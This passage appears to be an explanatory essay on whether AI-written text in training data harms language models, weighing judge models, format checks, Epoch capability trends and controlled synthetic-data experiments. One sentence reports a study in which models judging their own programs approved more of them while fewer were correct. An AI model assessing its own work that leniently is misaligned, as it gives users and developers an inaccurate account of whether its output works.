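| "Gridlark is the best choice for a small business" | Ask experienced users or a judging model | Costs that appear a year later |

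Advice like that in the last row has no single correct answer. It depends on the user's budget, skills and plans, and its consequences may take months to appear. A developer can ask another model to judge the advice, but if both models learned from the same popular tutorials, they may share a mistaken preference. Song and colleagues found a related problem even with code: models that judged their own programs approved more of them while fewer were correct.

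Checks on a lesson's form don't solve this. *K2-Horizon* describes keeping a response, for part of its training data, only if simple programs confirmed that it followed instructions such as a word limit or a required keyword. Such programs could confirm that a Gridlark tutorial mentions duplicates, but not that its advice about them is sensible.

Working code can also come with a wrong explanation. A lesson might correctly remove duplicates after a join but say that the order of the two steps doesn't matter. All its code would pass its tests, but a reader or model that relied on the explanation could later write a faulty program. People who have used the library for real work can still help check such explanations, whoever wrote them.

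### Leading models kept improving

A common reply to warnings about collapse is that AI text has been spreading across the web for several years while the best models have kept improving. The research group Epoch AI tracks this improvement with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its 11 November newsletter, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Over roughly the same period, Visokay and colleagues found that AI text made up a fast-growing share of web pages.

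These figures rule out the strongest warning, that AI text on the web would by now have stopped or reversed the overall progress of leading models. They also make it hard to argue that even a small amount of synthetic text ruins a model.

The index's gains don't show that AI text is harmless, because developers also used more computing power, improved their training methods, filtered their data and trained models by reinforcement learning. The index would have risen by 14 points a year if those changes had added 20 points and AI text had subtracted six, or if they had added 12 and AI text had added two.

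A combined score can also hide losses in rarely tested subjects, such as Gridlark's password option. The trend may also reflect how little AI text models have been trained on so far. Developers can filter out much of the AI text on the web, and outsiders can't tell how much of it the leading models were trained on.

Open models provide more direct evidence about the deliberate use of synthetic text. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was trained on a large amount of it and ranked first or second on most agent and coding tests in a comparison with four other open models. Heavy use of synthetic text is therefore compatible with strong performance, though the same model might have done better or worse with a different mix of training data.

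*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a small controlled comparison. The developers trained three versions of the same partly trained model, each on 10 billion tokens. The first used real web text, the second used synthetic questions and answers based on the same collection, and the third used a mixture. Their average scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. The developers chose the real text because it gave slightly better results on knowledge and mathematics.

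In both cases, developers selected or commissioned the text, rather than collecting AI-written pages by accident. To measure the effect of pages collected by accident, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, replacing the AI-written pages in one training set with human-written pages on the same subjects. They would have to test both models on rare subjects too.
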